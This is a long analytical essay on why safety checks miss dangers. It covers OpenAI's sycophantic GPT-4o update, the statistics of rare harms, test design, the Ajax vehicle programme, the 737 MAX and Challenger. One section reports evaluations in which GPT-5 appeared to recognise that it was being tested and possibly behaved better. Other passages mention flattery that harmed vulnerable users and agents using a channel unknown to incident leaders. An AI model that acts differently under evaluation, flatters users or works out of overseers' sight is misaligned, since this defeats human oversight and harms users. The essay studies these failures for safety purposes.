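By October 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits, and on the 14th eight states sued it too. No court had established the states' allegations (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesman replied that no system is perfect and pointed to the company's protections for younger users (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). In June, state attorneys general had already demanded internal documents on "sycophantic" behaviour (Ynetnews, *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*). Those documents might eventually reveal how the company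 approved the update.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that meant about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been ill or in despair without ChatGPT, so the figures indicate how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but not how many it harms. OpenAI also produced the figures after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default model.

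In the same publication, clinicians rated the models' replies in difficult conversations and found that the latest GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, depending on the subject. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The comparison suggests that GPT-4o in general handled these conversations worse than a later model could, but it does not show the effect of the April update on its own.

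### Rare harms

The sycophancy in the April update was common enough for users to notice within hours. Anyone looking for it would probably have found it in a few dozen conversations. Serious injuries are much rarer, so a test can miss them even when the testers know what to look for.

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen test conversations contain no example is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the chance that 1,000 test conversations will miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%.

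A rare behaviour can still occur many times in real use. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, according to an OpenAI product lead cited by the research firm Sacra. If each user had only one conversation a week, a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations would occur about 120,000 times a week. At the time of the April update, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, it would have occurred about 50,000 times a week.

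| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 1,000 test conversations miss it | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Expected cases a week at 1.2 billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 | 12 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | 12,000 |

A test that finds no failures therefore does not rule out many failures after release. If 1,000 random conversations contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3.6 million cases a week at ChatGPT's present size.

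Testers can find rare failures more easily by choosing difficult conversations instead of random ones. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in a mental health crisis and the model handles a tenth of those conversations badly, so that it fails in one conversation in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about one user in crisis. If testers instead write 1,000 conversations in which the user is in crisis, they should see about 100 failures.

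OpenAI tests for mental health emergencies with conversations it has chosen because models tend to fail them. On one such set, an earlier GPT-5 met the company's standard 27% of the time and its replacement 92%. These figures don't show how often either model fails in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often such conversations occur. The tests also cover only dangerous situations that someone has already thought of.

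An A/B test could detect a rare harm that nobody had written a test for, provided that it was large enough and the company measured how users were doing. Suppose a million people used each version, and 0.07% of those on the old one, or 700 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania. If the new version raised the rate by a quarter, 875 of its users would show these signs, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 75. With only 10,000 people on each version, the counts would be seven and about nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI described the group that tried the April update as small, without giving a number. Even a large group would not have helped, because in early 2025 the company was not searching conversations for signs of distress.

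Such a search also makes many mistakes. Suppose software catches 99% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous, it will catch 99 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 100 will be correct. The company must then either have people read the flagged conversations or accept a very rough estimate.

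### Long conversations

A model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it agrees with a strange belief at the start, its later replies are based partly on that agreement, and the user may return with a stronger version of the belief. A test with one prompt and one reply misses most of this escalation, and so did Meta's content standards.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and can weaken over many messages. The problem had already appeared in 2023, when, during long conversations, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, made threats and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. The episode prompted discussion inside OpenAI about how models might manipulate people. The company therefore had good reason, two years before the April update, to include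 long conversations in its tests.

OpenAI has since built a set of long conversations based on real ones, again selecting those in which models were likely to fail. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable on them. The same month, Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford laboratory that had tested GPT-5 with Common Sense Media, said the model gave much better advice than GPT-4o but could not detect harmful patterns across many exchanges. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards in long conversations meaningfully more reliable. Both findings can be true, because a model can keep refusing to give dangerous instructions late in a conversation without recognising that the user has been getting steadily worse.

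Even a long test conversation usually takes place in one sitting, but Lines talked to GPT-4o for weeks. Its memory feature carried details from one conversation into the next.

### Approval and welfare

In the A/B test of the April update, OpenAI counted it as a success when people came back every day. The company already had evidence that frequent use could be a bad sign. In autumn 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. As with teenagers and AI companions, heavy use could have caused the poor outcomes or resulted from them, but a rise in use did not prove that users were better off.

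Some OpenAI employees had worried for years about harm to vulnerable users. In 2020, when an app called Replika was using OpenAI's technology to power artificial friends, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at the company, examined how the technology responded to vulnerable people. It sometimes gave them disturbing, detailed guidance on eating disorders and suicide. Krueger told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

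After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should reduce the reward for compliments that please users only briefly, but it would not help a user who remains satisfied with a delusion for months.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. The new tests check, for example, whether a reply encourages someone to see friends and family. In difficult conversations involving emotional reliance, automated tests rated the latest GPT-5 as meeting OpenAI's standard 97% of the time, up from 50% for the previous version. This score comes closer to measuring users' welfare than a thumbs-up does, because clinicians helped define a good reply. However, OpenAI used the same detailed guides to train the model and to track its performance, so part of the gain shows only that the model learned to meet the guides'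 criteria. The tests also do not track whether users go on to see their friends.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results mean less if a model can tell that it is taking a test. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded in 48% of samples. In 14%, it showed awareness that testers were evaluating its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Apollo Research could not rule out that the model behaved better in these tests than it would in real use. OpenAI later wrote on its alignment blog that such awareness had already influenced the results of some evaluations.

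The size of the error depends on how often a model recognises a test and how much it changes its behaviour when it does. If a model misbehaves 5% of the time in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 14% of tests, the measured rate will be 4.3%, an error a reviewer could accept. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.5%. A new model could therefore look ten times safer than it is because it is better at spotting tests. Counts like Apollo's would also miss recognition that never appears in the model's written reasoning.

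Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this affected the review of the April update. The tests missed the update's sycophancy because they did not measure it.

### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an OpenAI method that deals with several of these problems at once. Researchers take past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, remove identifying information, and have the new model continue the conversations. They search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how often each known kind will occur after release. Once the model is public, they measure the real rates in the same way and compare them with the estimates.

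In a study of GPT-5.4, researchers looked at types of misbehaviour whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 92% of cases, the replays correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall. Forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts were right in 54% of cases, little better than chance. Difficult prompts can show that a model is capable of failing, but they seem to be a poor guide to whether users will see more failures or fewer.

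The new method also makes models less likely to recognise that they are being tested, because it uses real conversations. Models showed awareness of a test about as often in the replays as in actual use, unlike in traditional evaluations. Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private data, but *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes that they could use published conversations in a similar way.

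For rare harms, the gain depends on how many conversations a company replays. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations should appear about 30 times in 300,000 replays, enough to estimate its frequency to within roughly a third. A company with a billion users has enough conversations to do this, but software would have to grade most of the replies and would make the mistakes described above. The published results cover only 20 categories of misbehaviour, and the researchers regard replays as a complement to traditional tests. Deliberately difficult prompts remain the better way to look for a catastrophe that has never occurred in ordinary use.

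Replays might well have caught the flattery in the April update, since it was widespread and the method includes a search for new kinds of misbehaviour. They are less suited to detecting harm that builds up slowly. In each replayed conversation, the new model responds to a user influenced by the old model, which wrote the earlier replies. The replay therefore does not show what that user would believe after a month with the new model.

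## Findings that do not reach the people who decide

A test that reveals a danger does little good if the decision-maker never learns the result or hears it described in a way that makes it sound harmless. In 2014, British government scientists began to question the vibration testing of Ajax, a new family of armoured vehicles. By the end of 2019, soldiers who drove the vehicles were complaining. The responsible minister first heard of the problem in November 2020.

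Diane Vaughan's term structural secrecy covers the ordinary features of a large organisation that keep people from knowing what their colleagues know.

### How an organisation loses a warning

People who do different jobs learn different things and describe them in different words. A manager who can't follow an engineer's analysis has to trust the conclusion, and may read a phrase as routine when other engineers would take it as a serious warning.

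Senior people also can't read everything, so each level shortens what it passes up. Doubts are easy to cut because they take space to explain and often require no action from the reader. A single edit can turn "exposure is within limits if the company's model is right, which nobody has checked" into "exposure is within limits".

Two departments may each hold half the evidence of a hazard and have no manager in common until near the top of the organisation. If they share responsibility for the hazard, each can reasonably expect the other to raise the alarm. For example, three organisations worked on the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, and none took charge of the whole hazard.

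Vaughan also described warnings that arrive mixed with reassuring evidence, warnings that are weak because they are informal or hard to interpret, and warnings that come so often that they seem routine. More paperwork doesn't necessarily help, since it gives managers more to read before they find the important line.

### Ajax: the early warnings

General Dynamics builds Ajax in Wales. The Ministry of Defence ordered 589 vehicles in six variants in 2014, before the company had finished demonstrating the design. The Army was due to have its first usable group of vehicles by July 2020. The ministry's purchasing agency, Defence Equipment and Support, managed the contract with advice from the government's defence science laboratory, Dstl. An Army trials unit drove the vehicles. The senior responsible owner, a general, was responsible for the whole programme and two other major programmes, and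 also held a separate job.

David King, the Ministry of Defence's director of health and safety, led its *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021). *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (2023), by the barrister Clive Sheldon, later traced who knew what at each rank.

From 2014, Dstl questioned the vibration testing in its quarterly reports. In December 2018, after soldiers felt sick during company trials, the purchasing agency issued the ministry's first formal safety notice about the vibration. The notice warned that long exposure could injure people and called for a design change to reduce it. In the meantime, crews were to use a General Dynamics calculator to estimate how long they could safely spend in a vehicle at a given speed and on a given terrain. King found no sign that anyone fitted an engineering solution while soldiers were being exposed. Ministers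 told Parliament in December 2021 that the ministry had not acted on the notice (Parallel Parliament, 2021).

Crews' safety therefore depended on the calculator. Dstl reported in September 2019 that nobody had fully validated it, and warned in January 2020 that it might give figures that were too low. Even a small error matters because the decibel scale is logarithmic. Every 3 decibels of extra noise halves the safe exposure time, and 10 decibels cuts it to a tenth. If the calculator allowed a crew four hours but the noise was 10 decibels higher than it assumed, the crew would reach the limit in 24 minutes. Noise in the vehicles peaked at around 117 decibels, while the legal limit for a day's average exposure, measured at the ear, was 87.

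The company and the purchasing agency signed the twentieth version of a safety case in December 2019, 13 months late. The evidence did not show that the vehicle was "Safe by Design", so the signatories relied on restrictions and the calculator to make it "Safe to Operate". The senior responsible owner and the Army's leaders understood that safety depended on these controls, but the reports they received at the time did not mention noise, vibration or the doubts that their own scientists at Dstl had about the calculator.

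### Where the warnings stopped

The trials unit began rehearsals in late 2019, and vibration exceeded the legal limit on the first three days. Jeremy Quin (2021), then procurement minister, confirmed to Parliament that people had raised concerns before the formal trials started. In February 2020, the unit's commander wrote that relying on the company's unverified data and calculator was "unethical". Engineers at the purchasing agency reassured him that the controls were adequate and that instruments would measure the vibration, and he agreed to proceed. The trials began on 9 March without the instruments.

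Sheldon found that in March 2020 the full concern went no higher than brigadier or the civilian equivalent. He asked the people involved why they had not taken it further.

| Who | What they knew by summer 2020 | Why they did not take it further |
|---|---|---|
| Commander of the trials unit, a lieutenant colonel | Crews had symptoms, and nobody had verified the calculator | Expected the brigadier to tell the general above them both |
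| The brigadier | Noise and vibration were causing difficulties in the trials | Mentioned it briefly to the general, but expected the commander to report any serious danger himself |
| The Army's equipment safety officer | Soldiers had vibration-related illness, and the calculator was in doubt | Expected the commander to stop the trials or report the risk |
| Team leader at the purchasing agency | Crews had complained, and a report in August described ear damage | Wanted measurements before troubling senior people |

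The commander could report to the general through the brigadier, in the ordinary chain of command, or directly, in a separate chain for risks to life. He went through the brigadier, who assumed he would use the direct route. The general remembered hearing, for information only, that some soldiers had "tingly feet" for up to an hour after a drive. The commander did not formally pass the risk to the general until June 2021. Sheldon thought it unrealistic to expect a lieutenant colonel to halt the Army's largest programme without much more support from above.

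In spring 2020, Army safety specialists went outside their own reporting chain and took their evidence to the ministry's land safety regulator, where a team wrote a report called "Serious Safety Concerns with Ajax". It listed 11 problems, with vibration first, and recommended an immediate stop. The regulator's acting head withdrew it within a day because nobody had checked its quality or consulted the purchasing agency. The senior responsible owner had a copy but, according to Sheldon, probably never read it. Sheldon accepted that the withdrawal was in good faith. He also thought the programme's political profile had made senior people at the safety authority cautious.

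In August, naval medical researchers measured noise and vibration in two vehicles and stopped two-thirds of the way through because they feared injuring the crews. A note by a member of the purchasing agency's staff described short-term ear damage within hours, and one crew member's "spine feeling as though it is coming out of body". The team leader did not pass the note to his superiors because it was provisional and its author was not a medical specialist. Sheldon considered this an honest but mistaken judgement.

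The team leader had also looked for injuries in central records and found none. Anyone who checked only one source would have underestimated the problem. The Army's incident office had received only 12 reports by November 2020. General Dynamics' system had 23 entries from the Army's trials between December 2018 and May 2021. The trials unit's own spreadsheet listed 75 events with symptoms or possible injuries in the year from June 2020. The joint safety panel's minutes from the winter of 2019–20 mention twisted ankles and trapped fingers but no harm from noise or vibration.

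Each warning also had an innocent explanation. General Dynamics insisted that its own crews had no symptoms, and all tracked vehicles are noisy and shake. An Army officer told Sheldon that King saw tingling feet as harm while "the Army saw it as normal business". King concluded that the accumulated evidence justified stopping the trials, although no single event would have.

### What ministers heard, and who was hurt

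On 24 September 2020, the senior responsible owner for Ajax learned that soldiers might have lost hearing, and postponed the next trials. Five days later, he sent the ministry's investment committee a paper that described "a breakthrough in unlocking technical and safety issues". Staff had drafted it in July and August, and it took so long to clear that it was out of date. On 20 October, MPs heard that Ajax was coming into service. The procurement minister's office learned of the noise problem orally on 9 November, when the senior responsible owner banned driving the vehicles, and in writing on 13 November.

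The BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review* reports that James Cartlidge, a later procurement minister, stressed that Sheldon had not found that ministers or Parliament were misled. That summary is generous, because Sheldon concluded that each statement to MPs was accurate but that together they gave too positive an impression.

Quarterly reports to the ministry's head office from 2018 to April 2020 mentioned doubts about whether Ajax could meet noise and vibration law, as one of eight uncertainties under a single risk. Sheldon thought senior people missed this problem mainly because there were so many others. More reports of the same kind would probably not have helped.

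By December 2021, the ministry had identified 310 people exposed to noise and vibration from Ajax vehicles. Of these, 238 had returned to duty with no effect on their health and 17 were still seeing specialists. Another 11 had received recommendations for long-term restrictions on their exposure to noise, including four who developed hearing problems while working on Ajax. Four others had left the forces, some of them for reasons related to hearing loss. The remaining 40 had declined an assessment or not yet had one. The ministry could not establish that Ajax caused the hearing loss, and General Dynamics denied that the vehicles' performance was the root cause of the complaints.

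### Why the second assurance failed

Sheldon made 24 recommendations. The ministry told Parliament that it accepted 15 and agreed to the rest "in principle" (Cartlidge, 2023, *Ajax Lessons Learned Review*). Eight of the 24 dealt with how information moves upward, and the ministry fully accepted only two of those. By November 2023, it reported that it had completed half of the recommendations and created new routes for officials to raise safety concerns (Markson, 2023, *MoD creates more routes for officials to raise safety concerns following review*).

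In summer 2025, soldiers again fell ill during trials. The ministry said that a safety team had investigated and found "no systemic issues" (Padgett, *Fresh concerns over British Army's Ajax vehicle after soldiers sent to hospital*). So this time the complaints reached people whose job was to investigate them, who judged them to be isolated.

On 4 November 2025, the defence minister Luke Pollard took the unusual step of asking five senior people directly whether Ajax was safe. They were the senior responsible owner, the commander of the Field Army, the head of the Army, his deputy and the national armaments director. They reassured him, and the next day he declared that Ajax had reached initial operating capability, the point at which the Army could send a squadron on operations. Exercise Titan Storm began on Salisbury Plain just over a week later. The Army stopped it after eight days because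 soldiers were vomiting and shaking. *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026) reports that 33 soldiers had symptoms. Other accounts give 35, but two of those had symptoms unrelated to Ajax, according to Soha's *Giám đốc chương trình thiết giáp Ajax bị sa thải*, which draws on British reporting.

Another soldier fell ill during testing in December, and Pollard halted the testing too. In January 2026, he withdrew the declaration after a ministerial review found that officials had not raised safety issues at a high enough level and that briefings "did not reflect the full breadth" of the risks. *'Angry is an understatement'* (Markson, 2026) reports that the senior responsible owner lost the post.

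Pollard's five answers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the people giving them may have shared sources. If each person had a 20% chance of missing a known danger and all five checked independently, the chance of all five missing it would have been 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five relied on the same summary from the programme, it would still have been 20%. How far they shared sources is not public, but senior officers seldom inspect vehicles or read trial logs themselves. Pollard might have learned more by asking for the summer's medical reports, or for the name of the person most worried about the vehicle.

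He had also asked a yes-or-no question when the true answer was conditional. Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly later told MPs that Ajax was safe when used as designed, but that soldiers had not operated and maintained it within its specification. She said that track tension changes on a long cross-country drive and suggested that crews might have to check the tracks at every stop. Ward reports in *Army blames soldiers' 'user error' after Ajax crews left vomiting and shaking* that soldiers seemed unaware of any such requirement. If Reilly was right, information had also failed to pass down from the people who knew what the vehicle needed to the people driving it. Shephard's *UK plans to adopt "phased approach to restarting" British Army Ajax programme* reports that the Army's investigators found a combination of causes and no single mechanism.

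The engineer Jonathan Simcock published the independent review of this second failure on 30 November 2026. He found many faults in design and build quality, and concluded that Ajax had been far from ready for operations. He also reported that leaders often disregarded staff's concerns, and that some soldiers felt they had served as "crash test dummies", according to Nation.Cymru's *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*. Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026) reports that he found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers.

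Newsbomb's *Τι αποκαλύπτει νέα έκθεση-κόλαφος για τα βρετανικά τεθωρακισμένα οχήματα Ajax*, a second-hand Greek account of the review, reports that the commander of Britain's land forces advised beforehand that the vehicle was not ready. This is hard to reconcile with Felstead's list, which includes the Field Army's commander among those Pollard asked for reassurance. If the Newsbomb report is true, a clear warning got almost to the top without affecting the decision.

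Simcock saw many of the same failings as Sheldon, although the leadership had changed completely in between. He inferred that the causes lay more in the organisation's culture and systems than in individuals. That seems right, but the turnover may itself have been one of the causes, because when the ministry replaced the people who missed the first warnings, it lost much of its knowledge of how that had happened. King had counted five senior responsible owners since 2010, and the officer who signed the Army's safety case in July 2020 had held his post for only a few weeks.

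### The 737 MAX and its regulator

Information can get lost between a company and its regulator in the same way, because most of what the regulator knows comes from the company. Barkett and colleagues describe how Boeing employees acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did much of the safety analysis that the agency nominally oversaw.

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled. Flight-control software called MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. At first it worked only in rare, steep manoeuvres at high speed and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights revealed handling problems at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and a fault in one sensor could set it off. A congressional investigation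 later found that a Boeing engineer had asked about that weakness in a December 2015 email.

The safety assessment Boeing had given the FAA still described the smaller movement. In 2020, the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they had not known.

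Boeing had the same problem internally. Its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, who dealt with the FAA on training, had asked the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In November 2016, months after MCAS was changed to work at low speed, he discovered the change in a simulator. He messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators.

Up to that point, this looks like structural secrecy, but what followed is disputed. Forkner did not tell the FAA's training group about the change, and the group removed MCAS from its final report in 2017. In 2021, Boeing settled a criminal charge by admitting that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud the following year. A gap in a regulator's knowledge can therefore begin as an accident of organisation and continue because someone chooses not to correct it.

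An updated assessment might not have prevented the crashes. In 2019, American accident investigators found that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to the movement of the tail, but not how they would respond to the several alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. An FAA engineer who had the correct figure of 2.5 degrees could still have accepted Boeing's assumption that pilots would react quickly, but would at least have had a reason to question it.

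### Safety work inside AI companies

AI companies divide safety work too, partly for good reasons. In its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google described a separate team that tests models before release and shares only its general findings with the developers. The team withholds the individual test questions so that the developers can't train the model to pass. Under Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy, capability and safeguard reports went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company had to give staff a way to report breaches anonymously. The members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group come from across the company.

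These documents set out where a formal finding should go but give less guidance on observations that haven't yet become findings. OpenAI staff discussed GPT-4o's flattery on Slack before the April 2025 update, and in 2026 one team saw agents using a message board that the leaders of the July incident response did not know existed. As with the Ajax crews' complaints, the people who made these observations had no measurement or completed report to send upward.

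Barkett and colleagues argue that structural secrecy is already common in AI companies, because safety teams, product teams and leaders have different incentives and information. Their evidence includes the public departures of safety researchers who complained that products took priority. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, made that complaint when he resigned in May 2024. But he objected to the leaders' priorities, and he had been senior enough to put his case to them. His departure is better evidence that leaders heard a warning and gave other goals more weight than that the warning never reached them. People who resign in protest are also an unrepresentative sample of a company's safety staff.

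Outsiders can read the frameworks and the system cards, but they usually can't see which teams disagreed, what an early draft contained, or which results the chief executive read before approving a release. Much of what the public knows about this comes from leaks, lawsuits and former employees, as with Meta's internal messages about its chatbots. These sources mostly reveal failures, so they can't show how often a concern reaches the people who decide and stops a bad release.

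Sheldon interviewed people at every level of the Ajax programme, read thousands of pages of documents, and published what each rank knew and when. No AI company has released a comparable account of a release decision. METR's investigation at OpenAI came closest, but its terms excluded the company's response to the warnings. Until an investigator gets the kind of access Sheldon had, outsiders cannot tell whether an AI company that missed a danger lacked the information or held it in a department that was not making the decision.

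## Deadlines, competition and who has to prove what

People with the power to stop a plan may receive a warning and still go ahead. They usually have a deadline, and the evidence is often still unclear when the deadline arrives. The decision then depends on whether the people who want to go ahead or the people who want to wait have to prove their case. Programme pressure can shift the burden of proof, shorten the tests and make earlier successes look like proof of safety, without anyone breaking a rule.

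NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger is the best-documented example. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol recommended waiting for warmer weather, but the company's managers withdrew the recommendation later that night. By then, Thiokol and NASA had been accepting damage to the booster seals for more than four years.

### How the damage became acceptable

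Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments. A rubber O-ring at each joint kept the hot gas in, with a second ring as a backup. Nobody at Thiokol or NASA had expected the gas to touch the rings, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

A 1977 test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, which could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol disputed the size of the gap, and its engineers and Marshall's were still arguing about it when Challenger made its last flight.

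In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA required a working backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next flight. One manager involved told the commission he had assumed the backup would work in all but extreme cases.

Inspectors examined the boosters after almost every flight, and each time they found damage somebody had a reason for accepting it.

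| Flight | What inspectors found | Why the shuttle kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and began testing the putty |
| February 1984 | Erosion of two primary rings | Calculations and a laboratory test suggested that a ring could lose more than this and still seal |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed primary rings in both boosters, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable", partly because of the backup ring |
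| April 1985 | A primary ring at the nozzle had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had eroded too | Marshall concluded that a weak leak test had hidden a bad ring, and required a stronger test |

The reasoning of February 1984 left a margin of only about 5%. Thiokol had calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in the laboratory. When the nozzle ring lost almost twice the calculated maximum the following year, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, reasoned that the limit applied only to a ring that had sealed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for one kind of joint, it should have been suspect for the other.

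Mulloy responded to the April damage by placing a "launch constraint" on the shuttle. Despite its name, the constraint let flights continue if he showed at each readiness review that the damage was still within past experience. He waived it for six flights in a row and then for Challenger. He had the authority to do so, but Marshall broke a reporting rule by not telling the next level of management about the constraint.

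"Within past experience" is a weak standard, because the range of acceptable damage widens each time the shuttle survives a damaged ring. The pre-launch leak test even made damage more common. Technicians forced air between the rings, and higher pressure made the test more reliable but blew holes in the putty. As Marshall raised the pressure at the nozzle joints in two stages, the share of flights with damage or leakage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers on both sides knew about the connection but preferred the more reliable test.

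### The night before the launch

The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, in January 1985, and inspectors afterwards found jet-black grease between the rings. Thiokol then tested how well a compressed ring springs back. At 100°F it stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In a real booster, the rings had the best chance of sealing in the first 0.17 seconds.

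The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the seals colder than 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old rules, and that under the new rule the shuttle might have to wait until April.

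Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the damaged seals, could not quantify his concern when asked. Others pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so perhaps temperature didn't matter.

Counting the undamaged flights as well might have made the link between cold and joint damage clearer. The Rogers Commission listed seal temperatures and damage for every shuttle flight, including 23 whose boosters NASA recovered. Seven of the 23 had signs of heat or escaping gas at the joints between booster segments. These included all four flights with seals at 63°F or below, but only three of the 19 warmer ones. Of the 8,855 possible groups of four flights, 35 contain only damaged ones, so if temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be damaged was about 1 in 250.

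The stronger leak test does not account for this. For the 15 flights after Marshall raised the test pressure on these joints, the same calculation gives about 1 in 90. Choosing the 63°F cut-off after seeing the data exaggerates the result somewhat, but the engineers could have done the calculation that evening without new tests.

Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until it was clear that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund, Mason and two other managers decided to recommend the launch. At about 11 p.m. the company told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive.

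The data were already inconclusive at nine o'clock, when Thiokol recommended waiting. Mason later said that the managers gave new weight to tests in which O-rings had sealed with 0.125 inches cut away. Lund instead told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which it couldn't do. He said he noticed this change only days later. Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider.

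That kind of proof was impossible. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the seals held even on Challenger, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

Suppose a team can only estimate that the chance of losing the crew is between 1% and 20%. The shuttle waits if the people who want to launch must show that the risk is below 1%, and it flies if the people who want to wait must show that the risk is above 20%, because the evidence can't establish either. Whenever evidence is thin, as it usually is when conditions are new, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

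According to the Rogers Commission, no one had thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call, so nobody on it had the job of insisting on the usual burden of proof. Later that night, Mulloy told the shuttle programme manager that the ships sent to recover the boosters were struggling in bad weather. He didn't mention the seals because he considered that question settled at his own level of management.

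### What 24 successful flights prove

A run of successful flights, or of test conversations without a failure, can occur even when the failure rate is fairly high. If *p* is the chance of disaster on each flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁴, which equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.117. The shuttle's record of 24 successful flights was therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight.

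In an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman wrote that NASA estimates of the failure rate ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Twenty-four successes were only weak evidence for the managers' figure, because they would happen about 79% of the time at the engineers' rate and almost always at the managers'. Someone who initially thought both figures equally likely would have ended up only 56% confident in the managers' figure.

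Mulloy's argument also left out that inspectors had found seal damage or leakage on 12 of the last 15 flights. The calculation assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones, but none of those had launched with seals below 53°F.

### Did the managers gamble?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan argued that NASA managers lost sight of the danger gradually, through the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the amoral calculator model, in which managers weigh the costs and benefits of violating a safety norm and violate it when the benefits are greater. Deviance can become normal even when everyone follows procedure. Inspectors find something the design did not allow for, and engineers study it, explain it and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm their analysis, and the damage they accepted becomes the baseline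 for judging later findings.

Much of the testimony supports her. Boisjoly, who fought hardest against the launch, told the commission that he had a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. In August 1985, a briefing at NASA headquarters called for faster work on the seals but concluded it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. A cold calculation would probably have favoured delay anyway, since waiting a few days would have done far less harm than losing a shuttle and its crew.

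The commission judged the managers more harshly. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises it as concluding that they "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan's account is compatible with "should have known" but not with "had known".

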